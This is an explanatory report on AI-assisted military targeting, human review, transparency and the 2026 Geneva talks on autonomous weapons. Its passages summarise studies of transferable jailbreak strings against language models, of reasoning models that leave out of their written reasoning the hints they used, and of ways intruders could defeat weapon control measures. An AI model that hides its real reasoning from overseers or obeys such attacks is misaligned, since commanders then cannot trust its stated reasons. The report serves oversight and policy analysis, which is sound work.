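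For example, suppose software examines 100 vehicles and labels 50 of them as targets. The operator overrules it on five vehicles in each group, and so attacks 45 of the labelled targets and five of the others. That is half of all the vehicles, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Given the label, there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator did the opposite, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The operator's share is therefore 47 per cent. If the operator overruled only 1 per cent of labels, the share would be 8 per cent.

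The measure counts an operator's influence on decisions, whether or not that influence improves them. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100 per cent, while one who agreed with every label except to stop a single disastrous strike in a thousand decisions would score about 1 per cent.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to an ideal operator who knows how good the machine is and has separate information. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and both weigh mistakes the same way, the operator's share drops below 20 per cent. Such an operator defers because the machine is usually right. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, since people may take the blame for outcomes they hardly influenced. Their calculation leaves out time pressure and assumes that the operator and the machine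 observe different properties of the target. An operator who sees only the machine's camera image would contribute less.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The best-known claims about review times concern Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said staff often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They also said the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10 per cent of the marks were wrong.

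The Israel Defense Forces replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. They added that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

Both accounts can be partly true, because an examination can be required and still be brief. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the story of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, senior officers would bear more responsibility for the errors, but there would not necessarily be fewer errors. The 10 per cent figure also needs care. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats it as fact, without a source.

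### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from Maven, and 13,000 within a month. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a US Central Command spokesman, said the AI tools help soldiers make "smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) notes that the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on how the system had performed. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed but that people might be unable to keep up with it.

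Neither these statements nor the pace of the strikes shows how long anyone spent on a target or how many recommendations people rejected. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war.

In one better-documented error, a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. Unnamed sources familiar with the findings blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images show that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

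This account does not establish that Maven proposed the school. If the account is correct, a reviewer who checked the target against the agency's own records would have found a match. Someone who looked at a recent satellite image might have noticed the school's brightly painted walls.

Supporters of military AI hope it will make strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI had reduced civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia. Harm increased after the software was introduced, but the timing alone doesn't show that the software caused the increase.

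### A hundred flagged targets

Suppose software flags 100 targets, 10 of them wrongly, and a reviewer catches half of the errors. The reviewer would then approve five wrong targets. How many errors a reviewer catches depends on the time and evidence available.

| Review | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One reviewer checks all 100 | 5 |
| One reviewer has time for only 50, and the rest go through unchecked | 7.5 on average |
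| A second reviewer uses the same evidence and misses the same errors | 5 |
| A second reviewer uses separate evidence and catches half of what is left | 2.5 on average |
| An attacker has falsified the only reviewer's evidence | Up to 10 |
| An attacker has falsified the first reviewer's evidence but not the second's | About 5 |

If the attacker has falsified the reviewer's evidence, a careful reviewer does no better than a careless one, because every wrong target looks right. The approval may also do harm, since staff later in the process will assume someone has checked the targets. An attacker who can write to the map can also add wrong targets, so the total may exceed ten.

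Overseers need time and independent information to catch errors and deception. Information is independent if it was not corrupted by whatever corrupted the recommendation being checked. Two screens fed by the same server are one source. The operators whom Stuxnet deceived at Natanz had no independent source. Separate sources can also fail together, as when a plywood decoy launcher fools both a camera and a scout.

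Experiments on automation bias rarely test whether overseers catch deception, because they give participants wrong advice but accurate evidence. The American security tests of weapon systems come closer, because some testers worked inside the systems without the operators noticing.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Training probably helps, but the evidence is weak. The West Point cadets did better than the public, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues allowed for the cadets' higher practice scores. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

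In one trial, a short course in AI did not stop physicians from being misled by erroneous suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those given ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors diagnosed cases significantly less well than those given error-free suggestions. The average scores were 73 and 85 per cent respectively, according to a newsletter by Patel. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial could not test whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

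Changes to the interface have mixed results. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on bad advice if they must decide before seeing it, although *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) adds that they prefer designs without this step. But participants in the aircraft and drone experiments had to decide first, and many still abandoned correct answers.

Explanations of a computer's answer can increase over-reliance on it. They reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easier to check than to work out alone, as *Trusting the Tool* notes. For a targeting system, this favours showing the original report and its date rather than a confidence score. A reviewer who saw that a building's coordinates were nine years old would have a reason to ask for a new picture.

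Beck and colleagues also found that people corrected fewer errors when rejecting a suggestion took the extra effort of typing in the right value. Refusing a strike should therefore take no more work than approving one. A bonus for accuracy made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions.

When the threat is deception, a second source has the strongest case of the remedies, because the others leave the reviewer relying on whatever the attacker supplied. The American false alarms show that checking a second source can work under pressure. It takes time and sensors, and sometimes means missing real targets. If the second reviewer in the table also wrongly rejected one right target in ten, the force would lose 9 of its 90 right targets to prevent 2.5 wrong strikes. That loss is worth accepting for planned attacks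 on buildings, where a mistake may kill a school full of children and a delay usually does little harm.

A Patriot crew with a minute to respond may not be able to wait for a second source to confirm the threat. The safeguards have to be in place before the alarm: a working link to other radars, realistic practice with false alarms, and software that does not classify a returning aircraft as a missile.

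## What should be transparent, and to whom, when secrecy is also a defence?

Showing reviewers the source and age of a target's coordinates could prevent wrongful strikes. But an enemy would also want these records, because they reveal what an army knows and where its knowledge is out of date.

People who ask for transparency in military AI may want any of four things. Operators want to understand the system they use. Investigators want to reconstruct what happened in a particular strike. Governments want to see how other governments limit autonomy and review new weapons. Legislators and the public want to judge whether their armed forces use these systems lawfully and competently.

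| Who asks | What they need | What an enemy could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and commanders | What the system recognises, when it fails, and where its information comes from | Choose disguises that work |
| Investigators | Inputs, software versions and human decisions in one strike | Learn what the army's sensors see and how its crews react |
| Other governments | Limits on autonomy, methods of legal review, and evidence that the limits hold | Plan attacks around the limits |
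| Legislators and the public | Rules, numbers of strikes, error rates, civilian deaths, and who is responsible | Fairly little, if the figures are totals |

Few of these people need source code. A million lines of it would not help an operator understand the munition any better. A one-page list of the conditions in which the munition fails would help much more, but it would also be very useful to the enemy.

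### What an operator can understand

In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes two properties that people often confuse when they call a system a black box. A system is predictable if people can anticipate what it will do, and understandable if they can tell why it does it. A crew may know from experience that a munition overlooks launchers in snow without knowing why. Engineers may understand exactly how a program chooses its search route but be unable to predict which hillside the munition will be over in 20 minutes.

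Holland Michel also distinguishes technical predictability, or how consistently a system performs, from operational predictability, or how well people can anticipate its effects on a particular mission. A target-recognition model that scored 98 per cent in every test would be technically predictable. But if nobody knows what is in the search area, the crew still can't predict what the munition will strike. Access to the model wouldn't give them that information, so a smaller search area may improve operational predictability more than a better explanation of the model would.

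Engineers have tried to make models understandable by adding explanations, such as a heat map that colours the pixels that most influenced a label, but some of these maps explain very little. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues erased everything a trained network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers. Several heat-map methods still produced almost the same maps, which largely traced the edges of objects. Such a map would outline a launcher on the operator's screen even if the model had learned nothing about launchers.

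Accurate explanations don't reliably improve decisions either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its answers but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's answer whether it was right or wrong. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found no significant benefit from explanations.

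A language model can produce a fluent explanation of its output, which may be more misleading than a heat map. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a model used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both models are now well out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But a commander who reads a model's stated reasons for recommending a target still needs other evidence that the recommendation was based on them.

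The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from the program that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues showed its answers to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course, and 10 of them trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture the program had used, only 3 did. Like engineers deciding whether to approve a model, they had training, time and the job of judging it. An operator with ten seconds to decide has none of those advantages. Explanations are therefore more useful before a weapon enters service than during a mission.

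### Reconstructing a strike

Explainability is how well people can find out why a system produced an output. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what the system and its users did, and who was responsible. The strike on the farm, where an intruder had moved a launcher's position on the map, shows why an army may need traceability more than explainability. A perfect explanation of the munition's image recognition would show that it had matched a long trailer to the target profile, but would not reveal the intrusion.

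An investigator would want the scout's original report, every later change to the map entry, and the account that made each change. The record should also include the software and target profile in the munition, the image on the operator's screen, and when the operator looked and approved. Comparing the scout's report with the altered entry would reveal the intrusion in minutes.

The intruder could try to change the log as well, and so could an officer who was afraid of blame. Engineers can make such changes detectable with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. If *r*ₙ is the *n*th entry in the log, the computer calculates

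*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ),

where *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the result for the entry before. Each result therefore depends on the whole log up to that point. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 1,000, the stored results stop matching from that entry onward. A forger who controls the computer could recalculate them all, so the command post has to keep sending the latest result to someone the forger can't reach, such as an inspector general. That person learns nothing about the entries, provided that the computer mixes in random digits to prevent guessing.

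The method shows that nobody has changed an entry since the computer recorded it, but not that the entry was true. If a spoofer makes the munition calculate that it is over the search area when it isn't, the log will preserve the wrong position. A munition also destroys its memory when it explodes, so investigators get only what it has already transmitted. Weapons that fly without a radio link therefore leave the fewest records, and they also have the least supervision.

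### Opaque systems inside secret institutions

Most investigators of a military strike work for the government that carried it out. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, asks how outsiders could check their work. National security agencies are already a black box to the public. Courts usually defer to them, and legislators depend heavily on what the agencies choose to report. When the agencies use AI that their own staff cannot fully explain, the AI becomes a second black box inside the first. The public normally relies on an agency's lawyers and inspectors to question what it does in secret, but these officials may now be unable to get answers either.

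Deeks's main remedy is a law modelled on the American rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees of Congress. The law would require senior officials to approve the riskiest uses of AI and tell Congress, but not the public, about them. Deeks also wants lawmakers, agency lawyers and inspectors general to gain more technical expertise. She looks to less traditional checks too, including conditions that technology companies set on their products and that allies set on cooperation.

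The proposal would identify who is responsible for each risky decision while revealing little to an enemy. However, the few legislators who are informed may be unable to judge what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of a handful of members briefed on a secret surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the rules barred him from consulting his staff. A law like the one Deeks proposes should let committees consult engineers with security clearance. Companies are an even less dependable check. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract after its employees protested, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

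The public needs less detail than a committee does. Citizens could learn a good deal about whether human review works from the yearly number of strikes that relied on AI recommendations, the share of recommendations that reviewers rejected, and the number of strikes later found to be mistaken. Publishing these figures would not show an enemy how to hide a launcher, but governments may still resist it to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect security.

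### Does secrecy protect a weapon?

Armies have good security reasons to keep some things secret. An enemy who learns that a munition does not attack anything under a net can cover its equipment with nets. Publishing a flaw is also riskier when the repair takes months, as it often does for weapons.

Cryptographers have long held that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs applied this principle to military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), writing that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures it. Only the key should be secret, since an army can quickly change a key but not all its equipment.

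TETRA, a radio standard that police and some armed forces use, shows what can happen when designers ignore this. Its encryption methods stayed secret for more than 20 years. In 2023 researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue announced that they had extracted the methods from a radio and found that one, TEA1, cut its 80-bit key to 32 bits. An eavesdropper therefore had to try only about 4 billion keys, which an ordinary computer can do in around a minute. The full key would have had about 280 trillion times as many possibilities. Secrecy had kept many users from learning about the weakness without removing it. The standards body later agreed to publish the methods.

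Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to apply to machine learning because a model has no small key that its owner can change. The weights contain everything the model has learned, including its mistakes, and replacing them means retraining and testing the model again. An attacker who has the weights can design an adversarial example on a laptop and test it thousands of times before using it against the weapon.

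An explanation of a model's output can reveal the model's weights. The earlier linear model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by its own weight. An attacker who can submit images and see only the score learns one equation per image, so they need 10,000 images to work out all the weights, for instance by lighting one pixel at a time. If the system also returns a heat map of how strongly each pixel affects the score, one image is enough, because that map is the list of weights. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019) that simple neural networks leak in a similar way. The risk is small while the explanations stay on a crew's screen, but larger if an enemy captures a working terminal.

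Published models can also help people attack unpublished ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available language models to find strings of text that made the models obey harmful requests. They tried the same strings on commercial models whose weights they did not have. At best, the attacks worked 88 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5, 54 per cent on GPT-4 and 2 per cent on Claude 2. An army that adapts a public model should expect an enemy to test attacks on the original.

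Yet secrecy alone protects a model poorly. In RAND's experiment with small images, hiding the model from the attacker saved only 10 percentage points of accuracy. Publishing defences can expose the ones that don't work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences against adversarial examples and broke six completely and one partly. A laboratory that had developed one of these in secret might well have recommended it for use.

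An army can follow both principles if it designs and tests each weapon as though the enemy had a copy, but still keeps the weights, target profiles and unrepaired flaws secret. It can publish its testing methods, its rules for human approval and its totals. Secrecy then delays the enemy, which is useful in a war, but the weapon's safety doesn't depend on it.

### Why other governments cannot easily check

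Two munitions that differ only in the line of code that makes one of them wait for approval look identical and fly in the same way, so they can't be distinguished in satellite photographs as a missile silo can. A foreign inspector could read the software, but its owner could load a different version after the inspector left.

Inspection also reveals more than the owner wants to show. To confirm that the battery's munitions request approval, an inspector would have to study software that also contains the target profile and the response to jamming. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) treats this as a general obstacle. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but that transparency may also help a rival win a war. If no level of inspection can expose cheating without giving the rival too much military advantage, states will not agree, even when both would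 be better off with fewer weapons.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that governments could get round this by accepting intrusive inspections, limiting things that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's physical features and behaviour, or restricting the hardware needed to train the most capable models. A limit on how long a munition can fly is much easier to check than a rule about its software, since fuel and batteries take up space. But such a limit would not prove that a person approves each strike. Hardware restrictions would do little here, because a model that recognises launchers needs only a modest computer.

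In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to verify human approval of attacks. For each attack, a state would record what the operator saw and did, keep the recording secret, and give an international body only its hash. If another government later complained about a strike, the accused state could show only that strike's recording to inspectors, who could check it against the hash.

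This would settle some disputes without exposing a whole weapon. But a state could leave an unlawful attack out of the log, unless the weapon physically could not fire without making an entry. It could also stage a recording before calculating the hash. Even a genuine recording of someone pressing "approve" would not show that they had exercised judgement, because the person watching the light bulb presses it too.

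A protected chip inside the weapon could help an inspector detect software changes made after an inspection. The chip would calculate a hash of the program as it starts and sign the result, so that the inspector could compare it with the version examined earlier. The inspector would have to trust the chip, which the inspected state probably made or installed. Such methods can make cheating harder and help an honest government show that it hasn't cheated, but they can't give much warning if a government plans to remove the approval step on the first day of a war.

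Exchanging methods of legal review is less ambitious and more practical. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the Geneva talks, the British delegation said that a voluntary exchange of practice could build international confidence in the standards that states apply. A government could describe the questions its lawyers ask and the tests they require without revealing the answers or test results for any particular missile. Rivals would learn whether it takes reviews seriously, but they would have to trust what it said about the results.

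### Secret threats to nuclear command

Some military secrets are dangerous because the government that holds them cannot use them to warn its rivals. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay examine the gravest case in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). A state deters nuclear attack by showing its missiles, so that rivals know the damage they would suffer if they attacked. But a cyber operation against nuclear command and control, the computers and links through which leaders would order a launch, has to stay secret, because a victim who learned of it could repair the flaw or send the order another way.

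Suppose country A has secretly found a way to block country B's launch orders and believes it would work nine times out of ten. In a crisis, A puts the risk of nuclear retaliation at 10 per cent and expects B to back down. B doesn't know about the intrusion and thinks retaliation is almost certain, so it expects A to back down. If B knew what A knew, it would have reason to compromise, but A can't tell B without losing the advantage. Both governments may therefore hold firm, and the crisis may end in a war that neither expected.

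Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest when one side is much better at cyber operations than the other. They cite the Cold War precedent of Canopy Wing, an American programme for disrupting Soviet military command. East German intelligence learned of it through espionage, which gave the Soviets a chance to find countermeasures.

The argument depends on A trusting its own weapon. Maschmeyer's work on the limits of cyber operations gives A reason to doubt it, and a leader who thinks the operation has about an even chance of failing will probably be more careful. But intelligence officers who have spent years on an operation may not stress their doubts to a president. B's suspicion is a separate danger, even if A has no such weapon. If B fears that someone could block its launch orders, it may let more officers launch on their own authority, which makes an unauthorised or mistaken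 launch more likely.

Gartzke and Lindsay recommend that states improve rivals' understanding of their nuclear deterrents instead of undermining it. Governments could promise not to break into each other's nuclear command systems. Such a promise would be sensible, but as hard to verify as a limit on autonomy. An intruder who only wants to listen enters by the same routes as one who wants to block an order.

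### The Geneva clause

Diplomats at the Geneva talks tried to cover operators' understanding and investigators' records in a single clause. A delegation from Nottingham University offered definitions of the clause's four terms, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September 2026. It defined reliability as the probability that a system functions correctly. Predictability was the ability to anticipate the system's outputs and behaviour in foreseeable conditions, and explainability was the ability to understand those outputs and that behaviour. Traceability meant recording, keeping and reconstructing the system's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

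*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), an account of an online meeting on 28 January, reports that some observers complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the draft. The language was back in the draft final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, dates to 7 July. The ICRC said paragraph 39(c) requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and linked it to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The link is sound, because a commander has to anticipate how a weapon will behave in order to confine its effects to a military target.

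Delegates took up the clause on 2 September, when it was briefly numbered 40(c). Australia, Japan and Singapore were among those that wanted a qualifier such as "adequately". The British delegation pointed out that engineers use "traceable" to mean that the data and logic behind an AI system's output can be reconstructed, not that a weapon can be traced back to an accountable commander. Britain suggested referring only to explainability.

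The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, did the opposite. The next morning he circulated a revision that kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". He also changed the opening of the paragraph so that States would have to ensure only that a weapon could be understood, not that people actually understood it. According to the United Nations transcript, he thought understanding was difficult to ensure. This is a larger concession than it sounds, because engineers may be able to understand a munition that its crew does not understand at all.

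That afternoon the United States said it would prefer to delete the clause but was willing to work on the terms. Israel supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to the law of armed conflict. Turkey asked for a qualifier because nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns. Pakistan agreed and offered to accept a qualifier, but could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability. Switzerland asked how a force could assess the likely harm to civilians if it could not predict what its weapon would do.

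Turkey had a fair point, and a word such as "adequately" would have addressed it. Israel's complaint about unclear standards was harder to answer, since even the Nottingham definition of reliability set no minimum probability. But the law of armed conflict already contains standards without numerical thresholds, and a later treaty could have made these more precise.

The final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, dated 4 September, removes the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The chair presented the report the following week and described what remained as a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High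 Contracting Parties*.

Some of the lost substance may survive in other paragraphs. During the debate, a delegate from Utrecht University argued that the draft already covered predictability in its ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, reliability in its provisions on testing and bias, and explainability in its requirement of understanding. The delegate thought traceability was the least covered, and proposed that states keep operational logs sufficient to review how a weapon had functioned. This sentence was meant for a paragraph on mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. The next day, the chair's revision cut the words on investigation and reporting from that paragraph, leaving a sentence that the British delegation thought incomplete. Traceability therefore lost the most, although it matters most for accountability and an army can provide it without telling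 an enemy anything.

The document is not binding, and AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that in November the treaty's members extended the talks to 2028.

According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated shortly before the adoption that the report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets. The deleted clause had not demanded such sharing. A state could have met all four of its requirements with records and tests shown only to the state's own operators, lawyers and investigators. Turkey's statement is also compatible with keeping protected logs, publishing yearly totals and exchanging methods of legal review, none of which requires a government to hand over its code.

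## What do current and proposed rules require?

The clause that diplomats dropped in Geneva would not have been binding, but armed forces have legal duties that do not depend on those talks. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires commanders to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties apply to every weapon but include nothing specific to computers, so lawyers have to work out what follows when an enemy can interfere with a weapon.

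The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. The operator who approved the strike on the farm after an intruder had moved the launcher on the map therefore probably broke no rule. The intruder broke the rule against attacking civilians by steering another army's munition into a farmyard, and could hardly claim not to have known that people lived there after deleting the marker that showed it.

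If the law excuses an operator who was deceived, a duty to prevent the deception has to apply earlier, when the state designs or buys the weapon.

### Must a legal review consider hacking?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

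The article doesn't mention hacking, and reviewers can arguably ignore it. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, reviewers must consider a weapon's normal or expected use but need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. By this reasoning, the risk that an enemy might hijack a munition does not make it unlawful, just as the risk of theft does not make a rifle unlawful.

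The law forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target, and whether a munition can be depends on the conditions in which troops will use it. In Ukraine those conditions include constant jamming, so a review that assumed a clean satellite signal would test the weapon in conditions that hardly ever occur. The better view is that reviewers must consider what the weapon does under the interference an enemy is likely to attempt, though they don't have to assume that the enemy already has every password. If a munition breaks off its attack when it loses its position, the army loses only that munition. If it instead attacks whatever matches its target profile near a false position, the reviewers should demand a change or reject the weapon.

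A legal review covers only the software that the lawyers examined. The Geneva draft asked states to review new weapons and significant changes to existing ones, and delegates disagreed about this in September. The United States could not accept the sub-paragraph, according to the United Nations transcript. Ukraine called it an important safeguard against misuse, and Britain suggested limiting it to changes with a "material impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, according to the United Nations transcript of an earlier meeting.

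Britain's threshold makes sense for security because weapons need frequent updates, and known flaws would go unpatched for longer if lawyers had to review each update. A new target profile should still get a new review. Neither version deals with changes made by an intruder, since these would not be submitted for review. To catch them, the crew would have to check before launch that the munition carries the software the reviewers approved, for instance by comparing hashes.

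Ukraine also observed that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

### Guiding principle (f) and the texts that followed

Talks on lethal autonomous weapons began with a 2013 decision to hold informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire new weapons of this kind should consider physical security and other safeguards, "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", as well as the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapons.

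This duty is weak because a government could meet it by briefly considering the safeguards and then rejecting them. But it covers both an intruder in the software and false data from outside.

The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS covers human control in far more detail than cybersecurity, for which it has no express provision. Most of its measures are written as if only the weapon's owners give it instructions.

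| Measure in the December 2025 text | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Rewrite the limits, unless the weapon stores them where an intruder cannot reach them |
| Ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | Modify them personally, since an intruder is human |
| Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself | Block the order by jamming, or forge it to bring the weapon down |
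| Test the weapon, including in realistic simulations | Use any method the testers did not simulate |
| Provide understandable interfaces and train the operators | Show a well-trained operator a clear but false picture |

The second measure shows the problem best. *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch's statement to the group, describes it as an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters. That guards against a program that drifts from its orders as it learns. Adding the word "authorised" before "human" would have made it guard against intruders too.

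A lawyer could still argue that the text implies a security duty. It bans the use of a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires, and it asks states to ensure that "those responsible for their use" can anticipate and control those effects. A force cannot honestly claim to control the effects of its munitions if it knows an enemy can easily take them over. But implied duties are easy to dispute, and engineers and contractors rarely read a text for them.

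On 3 September 2026, according to the transcript, Russia proposed restoring a sentence from the group's 2019 report about risks to consider, including unintended engagements, loss of control of the system and acquisition by terrorist groups. South Korea thought the sentence might replace another paragraph. India wanted states to prevent the "diversion, theft or illicit acquisition" of autonomous weapons. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, postponed both proposals. Although hijacking a munition would cause a loss of control, nobody mentioned hacking or spoofing during that afternoon's reading of the draft.

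The group adopted its report the next evening. Presenting it a week later, in den Bosch listed its contents: a definition of the weapons, the application of IHL with related prohibitions, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability. Cybersecurity was not on the list, according to the United Nations transcript, but the final text may still mention it, since a summary can omit a single clause. Principle (f) still stands either way, because the group's mandate was to build on its earlier conclusions, not to replace them.

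The report no longer includes a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair explained, in the United Nations transcript of 3 September, that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Germany, Ireland and Chile were among those that regretted the removal. The paragraph could also have helped security, since it would have discouraged states from selling munitions they knew an enemy could easily redirect.

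### What the Review Conference decided

The parties to the CCW met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Campaigners had asked for a mandate to finish such a treaty within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

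The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying the *Guardian*, reports that Russia dragged out the talks to obstruct stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules either. The delegates finished on the morning of 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegates had objected to "negotiate". The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews reports that a binding protocol remains possible.

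Supporters of a treaty can cite several figures, but these measure different things. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that called for negotiations on an instrument. LB.ua reports that over 100 states wanted a new treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. This last figure is the best guide to how many states would have started negotiating immediately.

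The General Assembly decides by vote, so a majority could open negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty without Russian or American consent. States negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons this way, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The countries that build most autonomous weapons might also stay out of a treaty made this way.

### The case for a treaty and the case against

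In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC argued that existing law needs specific additions. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would reliably spare the wounded or those surrendering. It also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may no longer be one by the time a munition detects it.

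Austria wants a treaty partly because it fears that states will otherwise develop many conflicting interpretations of the law. It told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the remaining disagreements. Brazil fought to keep a paragraph that applies the rules from the design phase, which it called the most critical phase. Starting at the design phase also makes sense for security, because it is difficult to add protection to a finished weapon.

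Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law (IHL) already applies in full and that there was no convincing argument for further restrictions. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm.

The United States has raised narrower objections to the text. It wanted the text to use "must" only for what it considers existing legal obligations. It also questioned whether all rules apply regardless of technology, since some CCW protocols cover only particular weapons, such as mines. Its delegates praised the draft's overall approach on 3 September, but the United States still opposed a binding agreement in November.

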